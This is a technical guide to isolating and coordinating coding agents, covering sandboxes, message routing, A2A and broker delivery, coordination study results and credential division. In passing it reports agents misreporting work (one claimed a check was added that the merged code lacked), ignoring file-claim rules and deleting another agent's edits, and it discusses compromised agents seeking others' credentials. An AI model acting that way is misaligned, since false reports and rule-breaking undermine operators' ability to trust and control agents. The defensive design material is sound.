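Separate operating-system users work well when the operator trusts the code that both agents run and mainly wants to protect logins and personal settings. However, they change how the agents connect. A program normally runs as the user who started it, so if the fixer launches the tester directly, the tester runs under the fixer's account. The operator needs a launcher that switches to the tester's user and accepts only a commit and a question. An outside ACP program can be set up to start each agent under its own account. On Linux, Claude Code's inboxes accept messages only from the same user, so services that write to them from a different account stop working.

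Project settings need separate protection because they are in the repository rather than the home directory. Making a settings file read-only isn't enough if the agent can write to the folder, because it can usually delete the file and replace it. If the tester has its own copy of the repository, the fixer can't edit that copy later, but the fixer's commit can still include a changed settings file. The operator can have a script reject commits that change agent settings, or start the tester with `--bare`.

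A separate sandbox is better for the tester in the example, because separate users would no longer protect the fixer if the code the tester runs became root. The tester also needs its own network rules because it installs packages. NVIDIA's *What is the best way to run different coding agents* (2026) describes this arrangement in the company's OpenShell product, where each agent has its own container, files, network policy, unprivileged user and credentials. This is the vendor's own description, not an independent test.

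When the two agents run in separate sandboxes, the fixer can no longer start the tester as a local process. Built-in messaging does not cross the sandbox boundary either. Anthropic notes that a Claude Code session inside a container and one on the host cannot reach each other. The operator has to provide a way to send the request to the tester and return the test result to the fixer.

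## Carrying messages between agents in separate sandboxes

When an agent moves to its own sandbox, messages that refer to local files may stop being useful. Suppose the log reader tells the fixer that its findings are in `reports/checkout.md`. In the fixer's sandbox, that path may not exist or, worse, may point to an old file with the same name. In Claude Code, if a message to another session mentions a file with `@`, the harness delivers the mention as plain text without attaching the file, so the receiving agent can only look for that path on its own machine. The sender has to put the findings in the message or give an address that both agents can open.

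Agents in separate sandboxes can't use local sockets either, and sandbox products usually don't offer a network route instead. According to Docker's *Isolation layers*, each Docker sandbox is a microVM with its own network. Sandboxes cannot connect to each other directly, and all outbound TCP traffic goes through a proxy on the host that applies the operator's rules. Daytona's *Isolation* describes a similar default for its hosted sandboxes, but an operator can link a child sandbox to its parent so that they can reach each other by name. Linking the fixer and the tester would be risky, because code from the commit under test could then try to connect to any service the fixer's sandbox runs. A Daytona preview URL exposes a single port and requires a token unless the operator makes the sandbox public.

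The sender also loses track of whether the other agent is still running. In a shared sandbox, the fixer can look for the tester's process, but from a separate one it can only wait for a reply. If none comes, the request may never have arrived, the tester may still be working, it may have crashed halfway, or it may have finished and the network lost the reply. Engineers call this partial failure, where part of a system fails and the rest keeps running with no way to determine what happened. A deadline only sets when the fixer stops waiting. If it then repeats the request, the tester may do the work twice, and if it gives up, the work may never get done. Regular "still alive" signals help to detect a crashed machine, but a harness can keep sending them while its model repeats the same failing command.

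### A harness outside both sandboxes

One harness can run both agents from outside their sandboxes, so the sandboxes need no connection to each other. The harness runs the log reader's commands in one sandbox, receives the report as text and adds it to the fixer's conversation. If the report is a file, the harness copies it across. OpenAI describes this division for its Agents SDK, where the harness handles routing, approvals, tracing and recovery on infrastructure the operator trusts, while the sandbox runs commands and holds files. Because files pass through the harness, it is also a good place to run the file checks that OpenAI recommends.

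This works only if the operator controls a harness that can run both agents. The tester in the example runs in its own vendor's harness, so the operator would have to control that harness from outside, for example through ACP, or choose another route.

Anthropic rebuilt Managed Agents so that the harness runs outside the sandbox. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that the harness, session log and sandbox originally shared one container. This made file edits fast and avoided the need to design interfaces between services, but the session was lost if the container failed. Harness bugs, lost packets and container failures all looked the same from outside, and to investigate, engineers had to open a shell in a container that often held user data. Customers who wanted an agent to work inside their private cloud had to connect their network to Anthropic's or run the harness themselves.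 Model-written code also ran in the same container as credentials.

In the new design, the harness calls a container like any other tool, with `execute(name, input)`, and gets a string back. If the container fails, the harness passes the error to the model, which can retry in a new container. If the harness fails, a new one reads the session log and continues from the last event. The design also lets one harness use several containers, although Anthropic points out that choosing among several environments is harder for a model than working in one shell.

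Retrying in a new container can still repeat work. If the fixer's container fails during a `git push`, the error doesn't show whether the commit reached the server.

Anthropic reports that the change cut the median time to first token by roughly 60% and the 95th percentile by over 90%. Time to first token is the time from when a session accepts work to the model's first output. Previously, every session set up a container and cloned the repository before the model could start, even if it never ran a command. Now the harness creates a container only when the model needs one. These figures measure start-up time and don't show how fast a report gets from the log reader to the fixer. Each command may even take slightly longer because it now has to travel to a separate container.

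### A broker or queue

A broker is a service outside the agents' sandboxes that receives messages, checks them and passes them on. Many brokers store each message in a queue until the recipient confirms that it has handled the message. Both harnesses open outbound connections to the broker, so neither sandbox has to accept inbound ones. The chat server in Perot and Chen's demonstration is a broker. With Docker's sandboxes, the broker could run on the host, since an operator can allow a sandbox to reach a chosen host service.

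When the recipient's harness acknowledges a message, the broker deletes its copy. In at-most-once delivery, the fixer's harness acknowledges a fault report on arrival, so if it then crashes, the report is lost and nobody repairs the fault. In at-least-once delivery, the harness waits until the fixer has pushed its change, and the broker delivers the report again if the harness crashes before then. At-least-once delivery suits fault reports better because the harness can be programmed to recognise a duplicate but cannot recover a message that the broker has deleted.

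An agent may work on a message for longer than the broker waits for an acknowledgement. If the broker waits ten minutes and the fixer needs forty, the broker will deliver the report again while the fixer is still working on it. To prevent this, the fixer's harness can keep extending the deadline, or it can acknowledge the report as soon as it has saved it to its own durable storage. Redelivery can also change the order of messages, so a correction may arrive before the report it corrects. The fixer's harness can detect this if the messages are numbered, as with a mailbox.

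EMQX, which develops a broker for the MQTT messaging protocol, has published rules for carrying agent requests over MQTT. The sender should use MQTT's at-least-once setting, and must name a reply address and attach a value that the responder copies into its reply. That value is used only to match the reply to the request. The sender also creates a separate random identifier for the task, so it can ask about the task if it never receives a reply.

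An MQTT broker closes a connection if it receives nothing from a client for one and a half times an agreed interval. This detects a broken connection but not a stuck agent.

### Agent2Agent

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol that lets one agent delegate a task to an agent someone else runs, without seeing that agent's model, memory, tools or plans. MCP, by contrast, connects an agent to tools. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reports that Google released the protocol in April 2025, version 1.0 became final on 12 March 2026, and the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation in August.

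If the tester's operator offers it through A2A, the fixer's harness can request a test like this:

1. It downloads the tester's agent card, a JSON file at `/.well-known/agent-card.json` that lists the agent's skills, addresses and authentication requirements.
2. It chooses the first listed address whose format it supports and sends a message there with the commit and the question.
3. The tester's server creates a task and returns the task's ID. It can also answer a simple question directly, without creating a task.
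4. The task moves from submitted to working. It may pause because the tester needs more input or authorisation, and it ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected.
5. The server returns the test report as an artifact, which is the protocol's name for a task's output.

A finished task accepts no more messages, so the fixer has to start a new task with the same context ID to ask why `checkout_tax` failed. The tester can use that ID to recall the earlier exchange.

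Messages and artifacts consist of parts. According to Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a part can contain text, a file's raw bytes, a URL or structured data. In JSON, raw bytes take up about a third more space because the format encodes them as text. A URL keeps the message small, but the fixer can open it only if its sandbox allows access.

By default, the send call waits until the task ends or pauses. Ghumare considers this the most likely reason calls time out at a gateway. For a test suite that takes twenty minutes, the fixer's harness should set `returnImmediately` and then follow the task by polling the server at intervals, keeping a connection open for streamed updates, or registering a webhook, an address to which the server posts each update.

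Polling and streaming suit a sandboxed fixer because its harness opens the connection, but a webhook requires the fixer's side to accept inbound requests. A2A servers should refuse to post to private network addresses, to prevent anyone from using a webhook to attack an internal service. A webhook pointing directly to a sandbox on the company's private network would therefore normally fail.

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires servers to deliver streamed events in the order they occurred. If the connection breaks, the fixer's harness can resubscribe, and the new stream begins with the task's current state. Webhooks may deliver the same update more than once.

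Retrying a message may repeat work. The sender gives every message an ID, which servers may use to detect duplicates but don't have to. Suppose the server starts the tests and the network loses its reply. The fixer's harness doesn't have the task ID, because the server created it. If the harness resends the message, the server might detect the duplicate or might start a second test run. Version 1.0 added a way to list tasks, so the harness can first look for recent tasks that match its request. A second test run mostly wastes time, but a second request to a fixer could produce another change to the code.

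The lookup also fails if the server no longer has a record of the task. Ghumare warns that the libraries' sample set-up keeps tasks in memory and loses them on a restart, so operators should use a database.

Version differences can also break the exchange. A server treats a request without a version header as version 0.3, which uses different method names from the newer version. AWS, for example, documents requests to its hosted agent runtime with the older name `message/send`. A server can support both versions and list both on its card.

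### A shared volume or storage bucket

Large files are easier to exchange through storage that both sandboxes can reach. OpenAI's SDK can mount buckets from Amazon S3, Google Cloud Storage, Cloudflare R2 and Azure in a sandbox's workspace. A report may appear at different paths in the two workspaces, so the log reader should send the report's name within the bucket and a checksum, not a local path.

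The operator can limit what each side sees and changes. Daytona can mount just one folder of a shared volume in a sandbox. According to the University of Cambridge's guide to Docker's sandboxes, adding `:ro` to the path of an extra host directory mounts it read-only. If the log reader can write to the report folder and the fixer can only read it, code in the fixer's sandbox cannot use that folder to send anything back.

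As with files in a shared sandbox, the fixer's harness has to check for new reports unless the log reader sends a message. A mounted bucket may not support the safe rename that works on a local disk, so the log reader can upload the report first and then a small "ready" file containing the report's checksum.

Restoring a sandbox can cause confusion because OpenAI's snapshots skip mounted storage. If the operator restores the fixer from yesterday's snapshot, its workspace is a day old but the bucket contains today's reports.

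### A Git server

Agents can hand over code most easily through a Git server. The fixer pushes a branch, and the tester fetches the commit. The commit's hash identifies its exact contents, so both agents know they are referring to the same code. Pushing the same commit twice changes nothing. But Git is inconvenient for asking questions, and the tester still has to find out that there is a new commit.

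Docker's clone mode lets agents exchange commits through Git without a separate server. The agent works on a private clone inside its sandbox, and Docker makes that clone available as a Git remote on the host. A script on the host can fetch the fixer's commit and pass it on to the tester. Clone mode protects the host's repository from changes, but the agent can still read the whole working directory, including untracked files such as `.env`, which often contain credentials.

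The table compares the five routes. On every route, the recipient's model reads the message only when its harness next calls the model, which adds to the delay.

| Route | Delivery | Ordering | Delay | Size | What an administrator can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside harness | Direct; a failed sandbox returns an error | Set by the harness | Short | Limited by the model's context, unless the harness copies files | All messages and tool calls, if the harness logs them |
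| Broker or queue | Usually at least once | Often kept within a queue, but redelivery can change it | Short while both sides are connected | Limited by the broker | Messages and acknowledgements, unless encrypted |
| Agent2Agent | Retries may create duplicates | Kept within a stream | Short with streaming; up to one interval with polling | Limited by the server; URLs for large files | Messages, task states and artifacts, but not the other agent's internal steps |
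| Volume or bucket | The recipient must look | None, unless file names or numbers provide it | Up to one checking interval | Suits large files | Files, and access records if switched on |
| Git server | The recipient must fetch | Commit history | Up to one checking interval, or short with a notification | Suits source code | Commits and, usually, who pushed them |

### Claude Code sessions within and beyond one machine

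Claude Code routes messages differently depending on where the sessions run. Sessions on one machine write to each other's local sockets, or named pipes on Windows, without going through Anthropic's servers. Each session registers itself in files on disk, which other sessions read to find it. Sessions in the same container share these files and can exchange messages, but a session in a container and one on its host cannot reach each other locally because their files are separate.

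Messages to a session on another of the user's machines go through Anthropic's servers and arrive over a feature called Remote Control. Messages to a cloud session also go through those servers. To find these sessions, the sender needs a claude.ai login, not just an API key, and its own Remote Control connection. If that connection is off when the sender writes, the message can still go through, but it has no reply address, so the fixer could receive a fault report without being able to ask about it. Users can require their approval for each message before it leaves the machine.

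Within one machine, the harness rejects messages longer than about a million characters. It also rejects further messages after a rapid burst to one session, with an instruction for the sender's model to combine the rest or wait. Earlier versions reported such messages as sent even though the receiving session dropped them, so the sender had no reason to retry.

Two agents can also get into a loop, for example by thanking each other for every message. The receiving session limits how often one sender can write, drops identical messages that arrive within a short period, and queues at most 50 accepted messages. These limits stop a loop without anyone having to intervene. When the receiving session drops a message from an interactive session on the same machine, the harness tells the sending session why and advises its model not to resend the message immediately.

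The check for identical messages does not make retries safe. If the log reader's model rewrites its report before sending it again, the fixer may receive both versions. A retry with the same text could also get through if it arrives after the short period ends.

An agent can ask to be notified once when another session on the same machine becomes idle or exits, so it doesn't have to keep checking. If no notice arrives within 12 hours, the harness cancels the request and tells the agent. The notice isn't available across machines, where it would help most. A session started with `--bare` has no inbox, so a tester that uses this option to avoid the fixer's configuration cannot receive messages from other sessions.

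### One fault report, hop by hop

In one sandbox, the log reader's report has a short way to go:

1. The log reader saves its findings in `reports/checkout.md`, and its model calls SendMessage with the faulty line and the path.
2. Its harness writes the message to the fixer's inbox. If the write fails, the log reader gets an error at once.
3. The fixer's harness adds the message to the fixer's conversation.
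4. The fixer opens `reports/checkout.md`, which is the same file the log reader wrote.

If the fixer and the log reader have separate sandboxes, the operator could combine a broker for the message with a bucket for the file. The log reader's harness would send something like this:

```
{"id": "m-7f3", "from": "log-reader", "to": "fixer",
 "fault": "checkout.js:88",
 "report": "incidents/412/report.md", "sha256": "9c1e..."}
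```

The report then travels as follows:

1. The log reader's harness uploads the report to the bucket. It creates the ID `m-7f3`, saves the complete message on disk and sends it to the broker.
2. The broker checks that the message really comes from the log reader, stores it and acknowledges it.
3. The broker delivers the message over a connection that the fixer's harness opened.
4. The fixer's harness looks up `m-7f3` in its record of earlier messages. It finds nothing, so it marks the ID as started and gives the message to the model.
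5. The fixer downloads the report, and the harness compares the checksum. The fixer repairs line 88, and the harness pushes the commit to a branch named `fix/m-7f3`.
6. The harness marks `m-7f3` as done, saves the commit's hash and sends an acknowledgement to the broker. The connection breaks, and the acknowledgement never arrives.
7. The broker's deadline passes, so it delivers `m-7f3` again.
8. The fixer's harness finds that `m-7f3` is done. It doesn't call the model. It sends the acknowledgement again, and the broker deletes the message.

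Without the ID, the harness would have passed the second copy to the model as a new fault. The model might have found that line 88 was already correct, or searched for something else to change. A language model can also produce a different patch the second time, so comparing the two results would not reliably reveal the duplicate.

The network can also lose the broker's acknowledgement in step 2. The log reader's harness then resends the saved message with the same ID, and even if the broker stores both copies, the fixer's harness recognises the second as a duplicate. The harness should create the ID and handle the retry because if the model had to call SendMessage again, it might change the wording, and the harness would give the new message a new ID.

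A crash between the push in step 5 and the record in step 6 is harder to handle. The record is still marked "started", which doesn't show whether the push succeeded. After restarting, the harness can check whether `fix/m-7f3` exists on the Git server. If it does, the harness saves the commit's hash and sends the acknowledgement. If not, it can resume the work. Actions that leave nothing to look up, such as sending an email, need another protection against repeats. For example, the receiving service could accept the message ID and ignore a second request with the same ID.

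The fixer's harness also has to keep its record for as long as a duplicate could arrive. If the broker keeps unacknowledged messages for a week and the harness deletes old IDs after a day, a copy delivered on the third day would start the repair again.

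## Coordinating changes in one workspace or in separate copies

Even when messages arrive reliably, two agents that change the same code can spoil each other's work. The operator can let them edit one workspace, where each sees the other's edits at once but can also overwrite them. Alternatively, each agent can work in a separate copy of the repository until someone combines the copies. The changes may then conflict, or they may merge cleanly but produce a program that fails when it runs.

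### The fixer and the tester change one function

So far the tester has only run code. Suppose the company now lets it edit code too, to make the program easier to test. The checkout page uses this function:

```
function checkoutTotal(items) {
  return sum(items) * (1 + currentTaxRate());
}
```

The log reader has reported totals with fractions of a cent, so the fixer rounds the result. The tester wants to run its tests with a fixed tax rate, so it adds a parameter:

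```
// the fixer's version
function checkoutTotal(items) {
  return roundToCents(sum(items) * (1 + currentTaxRate()));
}

// the tester's version
function checkoutTotal(items, taxRate = currentTaxRate()) {
  return sum(items) * (1 + taxRate);
}
```

In a shared workspace, both agents might read the file before either edits it. The fixer saves its version, the tester then saves a version built from the old text, and the rounding disappears. A message in a mailbox file can be lost the same way. A harness can block an agent from saving a file that has changed since the agent last read it, but a shell command that rewrites the file bypasses that check. The agents can also interfere with each other without overwriting anything. If the tester runs the test suite while the fixer is halfway through an edit, a test may fail because the code is unfinished.

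With separate copies, both agents finish and commit. Both changed the `return` line, so Git reports a merge conflict, and someone has to write a version that does both jobs:

```
function checkoutTotal(items, taxRate = currentTaxRate()) {
  return roundToCents(sum(items) * (1 + taxRate));
}
```

Git reports conflicting edits, but it can also merge incompatible changes without reporting a conflict. Suppose the fixer makes the function return a whole number of cents, while the tester writes an invoice check in another file that expects dollars. Git merges both changes without a conflict because they are in different files. Each agent's tests passed in its own copy, but the merged program compares 1999 with 19.99.

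On one machine, operators usually create separate copies with Git worktrees. The command `git worktree add ../tester -b tester-work` creates a second directory on a new branch, and the operator starts the tester agent there. The new directory contains only files that Git tracks, so the tester has to install its packages again. The agents still share the machine's ports and databases. If both start the web service on port 3000, the second attempt fails. The agents' branches also have to be merged, as they do when agents in separate sandboxes exchange commits through a Git server.

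### Worktrees compared with a shared workspace

In *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, Geng and Neubig (2026) compared using one workspace with using separate copies. In their system, CAID, a manager agent divides a large programming job among engineer agents. It first works out how the parts depend on each other, then assigns each part only when everything it needs is complete. Each engineer works in its own worktree, runs the relevant tests and commits. The manager then merges the commit into the main branch. If the merge conflicts, the engineer who made the commit pulls the latest main branch, resolves the conflict and submits again.

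For comparison, the researchers kept the manager but put all the engineers in one workspace and told them to stay out of each other's files. They also ran a single agent. All three arrangements used Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Commit0-Lite, the agents had to implement 16 Python libraries from skeletons, and the score was the average share of unit tests passed. On PaperBench, they had to reproduce 20 research papers, and another model graded the code.

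| Benchmark | Single agent | Manager and shared workspace | Manager and worktrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0-Lite (4 engineers) | 53.1% | 56.1% | 59.1% |
| PaperBench (2 engineers) | 57.2% | 55.5% | 63.3% |

Geng and Neubig attribute the different pattern on PaperBench to the lack of a ready-made file structure. With a library skeleton, the manager can see which files exist and divide them among the engineers. A research paper has no such skeleton, so the manager has to infer the whole plan, and engineers in one workspace interfere with each other more easily. The worktree arrangement took fewer steps than the shared workspace on both benchmarks, so extra steps do not explain its higher scores.

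The evidence that worktrees work better than a shared workspace is still modest. The researchers report significance tests only for CAID against the single agent, not for the differences of 3.0 and 7.8 points between worktrees and a shared workspace. How the manager assigns work can also change a result considerably. On one library, minitorch, one CAID run passed 8.7% of the tests and another passed 34.3%. Only the better run assigned an engineer to a file that many tests depended on. Averaging over 16 libraries reduces this variation, but luck in the assignments could still account for the 3.0-point difference.

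With worktrees, CAID cost about four times as much as the single agent on Commit0-Lite and took more than twice as long, partly because the manager merges commits one after another. Adding engineers did not always help. On the simpy library, four engineers working in separate files reached 92.1%. With eight, the manager assigned different functions in the same file to several engineers, and the result fell to 44.3%. Worktrees kept their edits separate while they worked, but the overlapping changes still had to be merged into one file.

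### A shared workspace with file claims

In *AgentRoom*, Cho and Lee (2026) kept the agents in one workspace and tried to prevent collisions. Their system gives each agent tools to claim a file, see which agent holds each file, and message the others. The workspace merges simultaneous edits with a conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT), a data structure that combines edits from several writers without losing any text. But a CRDT cannot make the edits compatible. If two agents insert different signatures for `checkoutTotal` at the same point, the file keeps both and the program does not compile.

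Collisions are likely even with few agents. If N agents each pick a file at random from K candidates, the probability that at least two pick the same file is

1 − (1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K) … (1 − (N − 1)/K).

If each agent independently picks one of five files at random, the chance that at least two pick the same file is 20% for two agents and 81% for four. Cho and Lee expect the true rate to be higher, because agents with the same task and workspace do not choose independently.

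They tested several arrangements on one job, a financial ledger of at least 15 files, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a ten-minute limit. A model then scored the quality of each result from 0 to 1.

| Arrangement | Mean quality | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, separate copies | 0.456 | 12 |
| One agent | 0.544 | 32 |
| Two agents, shared workspace | 0.575 | 11 |
| The same, with instructions to cooperate | 0.588 | 7 |
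| The same, with claim and message tools too | 0.669 | 14 |

Separate copies did worst in these figures, which seems to contradict Geng and Neubig, but nobody merged the copies properly. A script combined the two sets of files, and where both agents had written the same file, the later version replaced the earlier one, so one agent's `server.ts` erased the other's. The low score shows what happens without an integrator and provides little evidence about worktrees that Git merges and tests check.

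The benefit of the claim tools is also uncertain. The increase from 0.588 to 0.669 comes from seven runs in one arrangement, and the statistical interval for the difference includes zero. The evidence that two agents do better than one is stronger, but two agents working for ten minutes use more computation than one. Across four jobs and three models, single agents also abandoned 40 of 131 runs, typically after writing one file, while pairs with the full set of tools abandoned 5 of 94. Some of the pairs' advantage may therefore come from having a second agent that keeps working when the first stops.

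### Two agents compared with one

Both of those studies used tasks that a single agent struggled to finish. Adding a second agent has lowered the success rate on smaller tasks that overlap.

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) is an early test of coordination between coding agents. It contains 652 tasks for 12 open-source libraries. Each task has two compatible features that usually touch the same code, and the average feature changes about 52 lines. Two agents each received one feature and worked in separate containers, with a tool for sending messages. A program then merged their changes, using a small model to clean up trivial conflicts, and ran the tests for both features. In the baseline, a single agent implemented both features.

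With GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, pairs of agents succeeded on about 25% of tasks, compared with about 50% for a single agent. The researchers report this as a 50% gap, measured relative to the single-agent rate. The average drop across all five models was smaller, at 30%, partly because two weaker models did poorly even alone, so their success rates had less room to fall.

In a smaller test with 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent added a feature, the merged code had to pass more tests, so some of the decline would have occurred even without coordination problems.

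*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and varied what the agents knew about each other. Its benchmark, ParallACT, has two kinds of task pair. In a contradictory pair, both tasks change the same code. A joint solution exists, but neither joining the two reference solutions nor merging them with Git produces working code. The rounding and tax-rate changes to `checkoutTotal` resemble such a pair. In a complementary pair, the agents' code must share an interface, as in the example with cents and dollars.

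The researchers ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 on 50 contradictory and 35 complementary pairs. They also ran three open-weight models, each in both Claude Code and Codex, on 155 pairs. The table shows the percentage of pairs where the combined code satisfied both tasks. The open-model columns are averages.

| Arrangement | Opus 4.8, contradictory | Opus 4.8, complementary | Open models, contradictory | Open models, complementary |
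|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both tasks | 62 | 86 | 60 | 72 |
| Hand-off: the second agent continues from the first one's code | 54 | 77 | 60 | 71 |
| Parallel, unaware of each other | 16 | 57 | 19 | 53 |
| Parallel, told that another agent exists | 26 | 60 | 19 | 58 |
| Parallel, free messages in a shared file | 20 | 63 | 24 | 66 |
| Parallel, messages at set points in a shared file | 22 | 71 | 27 | 64 |
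| Parallel, messages at set points through inboxes | 32 | 77 | 28 | 64 |
| Parallel, messages and the text of the other agent's task | 56 | 83 | 48 | 71 |

With Opus 4.8, one agent solved 31 of the 50 contradictory pairs, while two agents unaware of each other solved 8. In a further test, each agent could run the tests for its own task. Of the separate changes, 98% passed those tests, but only 38% of the combinations worked. Passing tests in separate copies is therefore poor evidence that the merged program works.

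One pair of tasks is much like the `checkoutTotal` example. In Ansible, a tool for automating servers, one agent had to change the rules for valid variable names, and the other had to add a parameter that allows dots in them. Both edited the function `isidentifier`. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 solved the pair as a single agent and in every hand-off, but failed in every parallel arrangement, even when each agent knew the other's task.

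The tasks do not show how often such collisions happen in practice, because the researchers chose pairs that need coordination. They also counted a run as successful if any of three ways of merging the code passed, which favours the parallel agents.

### Why messages did not help more

Messages closed little of the gap with a single agent on the contradictory pairs. The best messaging arrangement raised Opus 4.8 from 16% to 32%, but it used about twice as many tokens as one agent, and the improvement barely reached statistical significance. Messages closed more of the gap on the complementary pairs, where Opus 4.8 went from 57% to 77%, compared with 86% for one agent. That gain was not statistically significant with only 35 pairs. The open models went from 53% to 66%, compared with 72% for one agent. Messages seem more useful when agents have to agree on an interface than when both have to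 edit the same lines.

One reason is that agents often read messages too late. In Opus 4.8's runs, most agents sent a message before they started editing, but recipients left about a third of the messages unread and read fewer than a quarter before their first edit. They checked for messages mainly at the start and end of their work. Faster delivery would not solve everything. In CooperBench, the harness put each message into the recipient's next prompt, and Khatua and colleagues still found no significant difference in success between pairs with and without the message tool.

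Messages between agents did reduce merge conflicts in CooperBench. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, 29.4% of runs had a conflict, compared with 51.5% otherwise. But agents that agree on who edits which lines may never discuss what the code should do. In one case, two agents successfully divided the line ranges but failed because they had not agreed on the parameter values.

Khatua and colleagues also read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42% of them, an agent knew the other's plan but wrote its own code as if that work would not exist. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised. For example, one agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported it as done, but the merged code did not contain it. Its partner was working in a separate copy and could not see whether the check was there. The remaining 26% were failures of communication itself, such as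 unanswered questions.

On the contradictory pairs, Mediratta and colleagues found that 61% of the runs with a concrete agreement still ended in a merge conflict, usually because both agents then edited the same function. Results improved when each agent also received the other's task. In 85% of these runs, the agents named one owner for the disputed code. Runs with an owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% without one, though this is only a correlation. Part of the improvement came from going back to a single agent, since in 15% of the runs one agent did both tasks while the other withdrew.

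Seeing another agent's edits can also lead an agent to delete them. When the second agent in a hand-off could read the Git history of the first one's changes, the share of hand-offs in which it removed at least half of the first agent's new lines rose from 15% to 30%. The researchers had expected the history to protect the earlier work. Judging from the transcripts, the agents seem to have mistaken the earlier edits for a failed attempt at their own task. If the tester continues from the fixer's code, the operator should therefore tell it what the fixer was asked to do, not just show it the changes.

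### Separate copies are not separate sandboxes

The better scores in Geng and Neubig's results support giving agents separate copies of the code, and a separate sandbox is only one way to do that. The results don't show that agents work better in separate sandboxes, because worktrees separate only the files being edited. CooperBench doesn't show that agents work worse in separate sandboxes either.

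CooperBench used separate containers, but its single-agent baseline differs from the pairs in more than the boundary. The single agent knows both tasks, remembers every edit and has nothing to merge, while each pair has two models, two conversations and two sets of changes. Khatua and colleagues did not run the same pairs in one container, so their results don't show whether the boundary caused any of the loss. Mediratta and colleagues varied awareness, messages and the order of work, but their parallel agents always kept their changes separate until the end. An agent saw another's edits only in the hand-offs, after the other had stopped working.

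None of the four studies isolates the effect of a sandbox boundary on coordination. To do that, researchers would have to give the same pairs of agents the same tasks, message tool and merge procedure in three arrangements: one directory, two worktrees in one sandbox, and two clones in separate sandboxes. Agents would probably write similar code in worktrees and in clones, except where those sharing a sandbox interfere with each other through a shared port or database. The studies also measured whether the code worked, not whether a misled agent could harm another, so they don't justify putting agents with different levels of trust in one sandbox.

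### Claims, locks, agreed interfaces and an integrator

Operators can combine several protections, because each prevents a different failure.

Agents can claim files as well as tasks. If the fixer claims `checkout.js`, the tester can choose other work, so they don't make conflicting changes or do the same job twice. Agents that are unaware of each other sometimes duplicate work. In one complementary pair from ParallACT, one agent was supposed to generate identifiers for a type of network switch and the other to use them. The second agent didn't know about the first, so it wrote its own code to generate them, and the changes conflicted. When the agents knew about each other, the combined result passed.

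Claims depend on the agents' cooperation. AgentRoom rejects a second claim on a file, but an agent can still write to the file without claiming it. Cho and Lee report that agents typically ignore the rules when another agent stalls. Ignoring them can let a job finish when its file would otherwise stay blocked, but a time limit on each claim is safer. When the fixer's claim on `checkout.js` expires, the tester can take over the file without guessing whether the fixer is still working.

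A lock is stronger than a claim if the harness enforces it, for example by refusing the tester's edits to a file while the fixer holds the lock. As with a mailbox file, holding the lock for the whole edit prevents lost edits in a shared workspace, but the edits may still be incompatible. The fixer could change `checkoutTotal` to return cents and release the lock, and the tester could then lock a different file and edit an invoice check there that still expects dollars.

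To prevent that mistake, the agents need to agree on an interface: the function's name, its parameters, and the type and unit of its result. In more than half of Opus 4.8's failures on the complementary pairs, the two halves merged cleanly but then failed because they used different names, signatures or data formats. An operator can settle the interface before parallel work begins by committing an empty function with a description. In Geng and Neubig's system, the manager commits missing functions this way before the engineers' branches start, so all the engineers see the same definitions. Even with an agreed interface, two agents can still rewrite the body of the same function, so that function also needs a single owner.

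A final integrator, which can be a person, an agent or a script, finds the remaining problems by merging one branch at a time and running everyone's tests after each merge. The tests are essential because Git cannot detect that one file uses cents and another uses dollars. To resolve a merge conflict, the integrator should have both task descriptions as well as both changes. Otherwise it might keep the tester's new parameter and drop the fixer's rounding, because it can't tell from the code why the rounding matters.

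No study here shows how much a capable integrator would recover. Khatua et al. and Mediratta et al. used only small models trained to resolve conflicts in text. In ParallACT, using such a model raised the open models' success on contradictory pairs from 9% with an ordinary Git merge to 19%, still far below the 60% achieved with a hand-off. In an early trial of CAID on eight libraries, the pass rate rose from 55.1% when engineers checked only their own work to 60.2% when the manager reviewed each engineer's code before merging it, but the runs took about 64% longer.

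When two tasks clearly need the same function, it is usually better to run them one after the other. On the contradictory pairs, a hand-off between Opus 4.8 agents used about as many tokens as parallel work and succeeded more than three times as often. In a hand-off, the fixer would round the total and commit, and the tester would then add its parameter to the finished function. Taking turns suits small overlapping changes better than large jobs. In Cho and Lee's ledger test, a sequential pipeline of agents scored 0.333, below every other arrangement, though over only six runs.

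Hand-offs also need a check, so the integrator should rerun the fixer's tests after the tester finishes. On the contradictory pairs, the second agent removed at least half of the first agent's new lines in 23% of hand-offs. The first task's tests passed in only 37% of those runs, compared with 73% when the work survived.

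## Dividing credentials among agents and identifying senders

Agents that take turns on one function need the same code but not the same credentials. The tester can add its parameter to `checkoutTotal` without permission to push to the company's Git server. Under the security principle of least privilege, each program gets only the access its task requires. This matters more for agents than for ordinary programs, because a line of text can change what an agent tries to do. The operator should assume that an agent may try to use all the access it has.

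### From a list of needs to a set of sandboxes

The operator can work out the division in four steps:

1. List what each agent must read, change and connect to, and find the narrowest credential that allows it.
2. Group the agents that may safely share. Two agents belong in one group only if either could have everything the other has without causing a problem.
3. Give each group its own sandbox, with only that group's files and network access.
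4. Keep long-lived secrets outside all the sandboxes. Code that copies such a secret can go on using it after the operator deletes the sandbox.

For the repair of the web service, the first step might produce this list:

| Agent | Must read | Must change | Credential | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log reader | Logs, source code | Nothing | Read-only token for the log server | Reads text that outsiders wrote |
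| Fixer | Reports, repository, test results | Branches starting with `fix/` | Push credential for the Git server | Acts on other agents' reports |
| Tester | The commit, the test suite | Nothing outside its sandbox | Download token for the private package registry | Runs whatever code is in the commit |

A script outside the sandboxes copies the source code to the log reader and each commit to the tester, so neither needs a Git credential. No two of these agents can safely share a sandbox, because an attacker who controlled the log reader or the tester would want the fixer's push credential. But five log readers that used the same token to read the same logs could share one, since none of them would gain any access from the others.

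### Counting agents and credentials

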